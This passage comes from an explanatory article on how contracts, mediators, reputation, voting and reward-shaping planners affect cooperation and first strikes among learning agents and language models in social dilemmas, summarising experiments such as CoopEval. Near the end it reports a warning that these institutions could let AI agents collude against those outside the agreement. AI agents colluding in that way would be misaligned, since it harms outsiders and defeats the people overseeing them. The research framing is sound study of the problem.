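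Selfish agents have a reason to sign the contract. Without it, they expect to defect and get −2 each. With it, they expect to cooperate and get −1 each, and neither has to pay anything. The same applies to two agents that expect to fight in the Stag Hunt above.

Christoffersen and colleagues turn this into a general method for Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, every other agent must accept it, and the agents then play with their rewards changed accordingly. If all agents can see the full state of the game and the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. (In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards.)

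In experiments with two, four and eight learners, contracts led to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while selfish learners without contracts kept defecting. Letting agents voluntarily give each other rewards didn't help, because they weren't committed to giving and could always keep their rewards and defect.

More complex games needed a different training method, because agents settled on poor contracts before they had learned how to act under good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, and only later let them learn which to propose and accept. In Harvest, a version of the commons game, the contract made an agent pay the others when it picked an apple with few other apples nearby. With four and eight agents, training with contracts did at least as well as training a single controller for the whole group. This shows that contracts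 can limit overharvesting, but the researchers had removed the beam, so the experiment didn't test whether contracts reduce attacks.

Suppose A and B can each let a mediator act for them in the Stag Hunt. The mediator announces in advance that it will hold back for both if both delegate, and that if only one delegates, it will attack the other on that agent's behalf. A can then delegate without risking the payoff of −3, because the mediator never holds back against a rival that might attack. A rival that refuses to delegate in order to attack gets 1 instead of 3. However, the mediator also attacks a peaceful agent that simply hasn't delegated.

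For this to work, the mediator has to know who has delegated before anyone acts, and agents that delegate can't take back control afterwards.

### Which institution works best for language models?

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other's prices. In a trust game, an investor relies on a partner to share the returns. In a public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool.

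The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played against each other in all combinations, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the versions with mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, the models voted, and each then chose whether to use the winning plan.

The scores for the four dilemmas run from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The second column shows the results after simulated selection, in which more successful models become more common. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt, in which full cooperation earns each player 5 points.

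| Institution | Four dilemmas | After selection | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested | 4.96 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

The ranking of the institutions almost reverses between the four dilemmas and the Stag Hunt, with contracts falling from best to worst and reputation rising from worst to best. This makes sense if the dilemmas mainly require changing payoffs and the Stag Hunt mainly requires reassurance. A record of a partner's past cooperation lowers *p*, which is enough when fear is the only motive.

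Another reason is that contracts add complexity, which weaker models seem to have had trouble understanding. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged about 3.5 points in the Stag Hunt with contracts, almost the same as they earned with no institution.

The fuller record lowered the scores, although in theory it should help more because it distinguishes punishers from aggressors. When reputation was in place, models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts make changed incentives explicit, whereas a model has to interpret a history and infer what it predicts. He adds that a reputation system with an agreed rule for judging behaviour might do better.

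The experiment has several limits as a guide to preventing first strikes:

- No player can disable another, so repetition looks more dependable than it would between armed agents.
- Contracts and mediators can't fail, and nobody can break an agreement.
- Each combination of models, game and institution ran only three times, so only the averages are informative.
- Each institution had only one or two versions, and a different version could change the ranking.

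Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four institutions can support cooperation between rational players, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under each, so agents may still fail to reach cooperation.

### A vote for a sovereign

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people escape a war of all against all by giving their power to a sovereign. Long built this idea into a game for four learners. Each agent moves around a four-by-four grid, claims the squares it visits and earns 1 point per turn for each square it holds. An agent that invades another's square gains 10 points, and the victim loses 25. Ordinary learners invaded each other throughout and scored barely better than agents that moved at random.

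Long then added a regular vote. If at least three of the four agents vote to defer to the sovereign, all four must stay on their own land until the next vote, and each gets a bonus. If the vote fails, those who voted to defer lose 10 points. When Long combined the vote and the sovereign with a modified learning rule that lets agents learn from each other's experience, invasions fell to zero and total rewards rose quickly.

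The drop in invasions is less impressive than it looks, because the agents learned to vote for restraint and a successful vote makes invading impossible. The penalty for a failed vote also makes choosing peace alone more dangerous, and that danger is the problem a sovereign is supposed to solve.

The vote alone wasn't enough. The ordinary learners could also vote, but they did so inconsistently and learned nothing from the sovereign's bonus. Long ran the comparison three times but never tested the three changes separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

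He also estimated the game's payoffs by pairing the two kinds of learner. In one run, *R* was 0.459, *T* 0.446, *S* 0.426 and *P* 0.455. These payoffs form a Stag Hunt with a strike threshold of about 31%. But mutual restraint earned only 1% more than mutual invasion, and a third of the 15 runs didn't produce a Stag Hunt, so this is weak evidence that fear drove the invasions.

### Changing what agents value

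Institutions don't change an agent's goals, but a designer who controls training can. The designer can make agents care about each other's rewards, as in the prosocial learners described earlier, or about fairness. The Harvest and Cleanup games that Christoffersen and colleagues used come from a 2018 paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. An inequity-averse agent loses some reward when it earns more than others, when it earns less, or in either case, depending on its design.

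These two kinds of aversion have opposite effects on the strike threshold. In the Stag Hunt with *S* = −3, a successful attacker ends up 6 points ahead of its victim. If A loses half a point for each point it is ahead, its *T* falls from 3 to 0 and its threshold rises from 20% to 50%. If A loses half a point for each point it is behind, its *S* falls from −3 to −6 and its threshold falls from 20% to 12.5%. If A has both aversions, its threshold is 36%. An agent that dislikes being behind but not being ahead is therefore quicker to strike first than a purely selfish one.

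Language models seem to lack inequity aversion, at least when told to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues found that models almost never cited it as a reason for their choices.

When agents care about only some of the others, aggression can become concentrated in one agent. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) gave agents in Harvest preferences about particular neighbours. In groups whose members were all linked to one another, one member typically became about three times as aggressive as its allies. Its firing rate jumped, then settled at a lower level. This could be a division of labour in which one agent guards the food for the rest, but that agent is still a threat to outsiders.

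### Newcomers

A peaceful society has to cope with agents trained elsewhere. Melting Pot's peaceful groups could lose the ability to defend themselves, and institutions also have weaknesses. In CoopEval, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. An aggressor could exploit this by returning under a new identity, if the environment allows it.

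The initial share of aggressive agents also matters. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated social dilemma. Successful strategies then spread through a population of 12. When ChatGPT-4o wrote the strategies under the default prompt, aggression took over in 14% of runs that began with equal numbers of each type, and in 66% of runs that began with two thirds of the population aggressive.

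If strategies had spread purely by chance, those figures would have been 33% and 67%. Repetition therefore helped the other strategies hold off an aggressive minority but gave them no advantage against an aggressive majority.

Agents trained with different methods can come into conflict even when nobody intends aggression. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that clean a river, collect apples, and can hit one another. Agents trained with a cooperative method hit more when they met ordinary learners than when they met others trained the same way. Despite the extra hitting, the mixed group earned more than a group made up only of ordinary learners.

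### Who gets the benefits of peace?

A contract can end a conflict and leave one side with nearly all the gains. Suppose A and B expect to fight in the Stag Hunt, which would give them 1 each, while peace would give them 8 in total. If only A can propose a contract, it can demand a signing payment that leaves B with just over 1, so B still does slightly better by accepting and A keeps almost 7.

Christoffersen and colleagues show that this is a general feature of their method, because the proposer gets the whole improvement. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because one of them may then act to improve what it would get if talks failed, which can leave the group with less than the best total. Capping the payments would make the outcome fairer, but the cap may be too low to make peace worthwhile.

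Language models also divided the benefits unevenly. In CoopEval's public goods game, everyone earns 1.0 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. With contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. The uncertainty around both figures is large, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

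Tewolde warns that the same institutions could help agents collude against those outside the agreement. Among armed agents, this could produce a group whose members never fight each other but are better at attacking everyone else.

### Can the enforcer ever leave?

Fines, contracts and mediators all need a way to identify attackers and act on that information. In the Stag Hunt above, a reliable fine of 4 raises the threshold from 20% to 100%. If the enforcer catches 90% of attackers but also mistakenly fines 20% of peaceful agents, the fine reduces the payoff of attacking relative to holding back by only 2.8, and the threshold is 76%. Peaceful agents also lose an average of 0.8 each to mistaken fines.

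*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested whether agents keep cooperating once nobody enforces it. Two learners played a matrix game while a third agent, the planner, learned to reward or fine them after seeing what they did. Each learner began by defecting 75% of the time. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers switched the planner off and the learners played another 4,000. The table shows the chance that both learners cooperate.

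| Game | Motives to defect | Without a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Greed and fear | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | Greed | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | Fear | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

After the fines stopped, peace lasted only in the Stag Hunt. There, the planner had brought both learners below their strike threshold of 50%, so neither had a reason to return to defecting. In the other two games, greed remained, so at least one learner went back to defecting.

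Continued enforcement can require little intervention. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which required less and less intervention as defection became rare.

A planner that can only move rewards from one player to the other is less reliable when fear is the motive. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation under this restriction averaged 69.2%, and the spread of the results implies that seven of the ten runs reached peace and three failed completely. By the calculation used for compensation above, moving slightly more than 1 from a lone defector to its victim would have removed fear, the only motive for defecting in this game, and the planner could move up to 3. Baumann and colleagues point out that redistribution can't make mutual defection worse or mutual cooperation better, but neither was necessary here. In the three failed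 runs, the planner could have brought about peace but didn't learn how.
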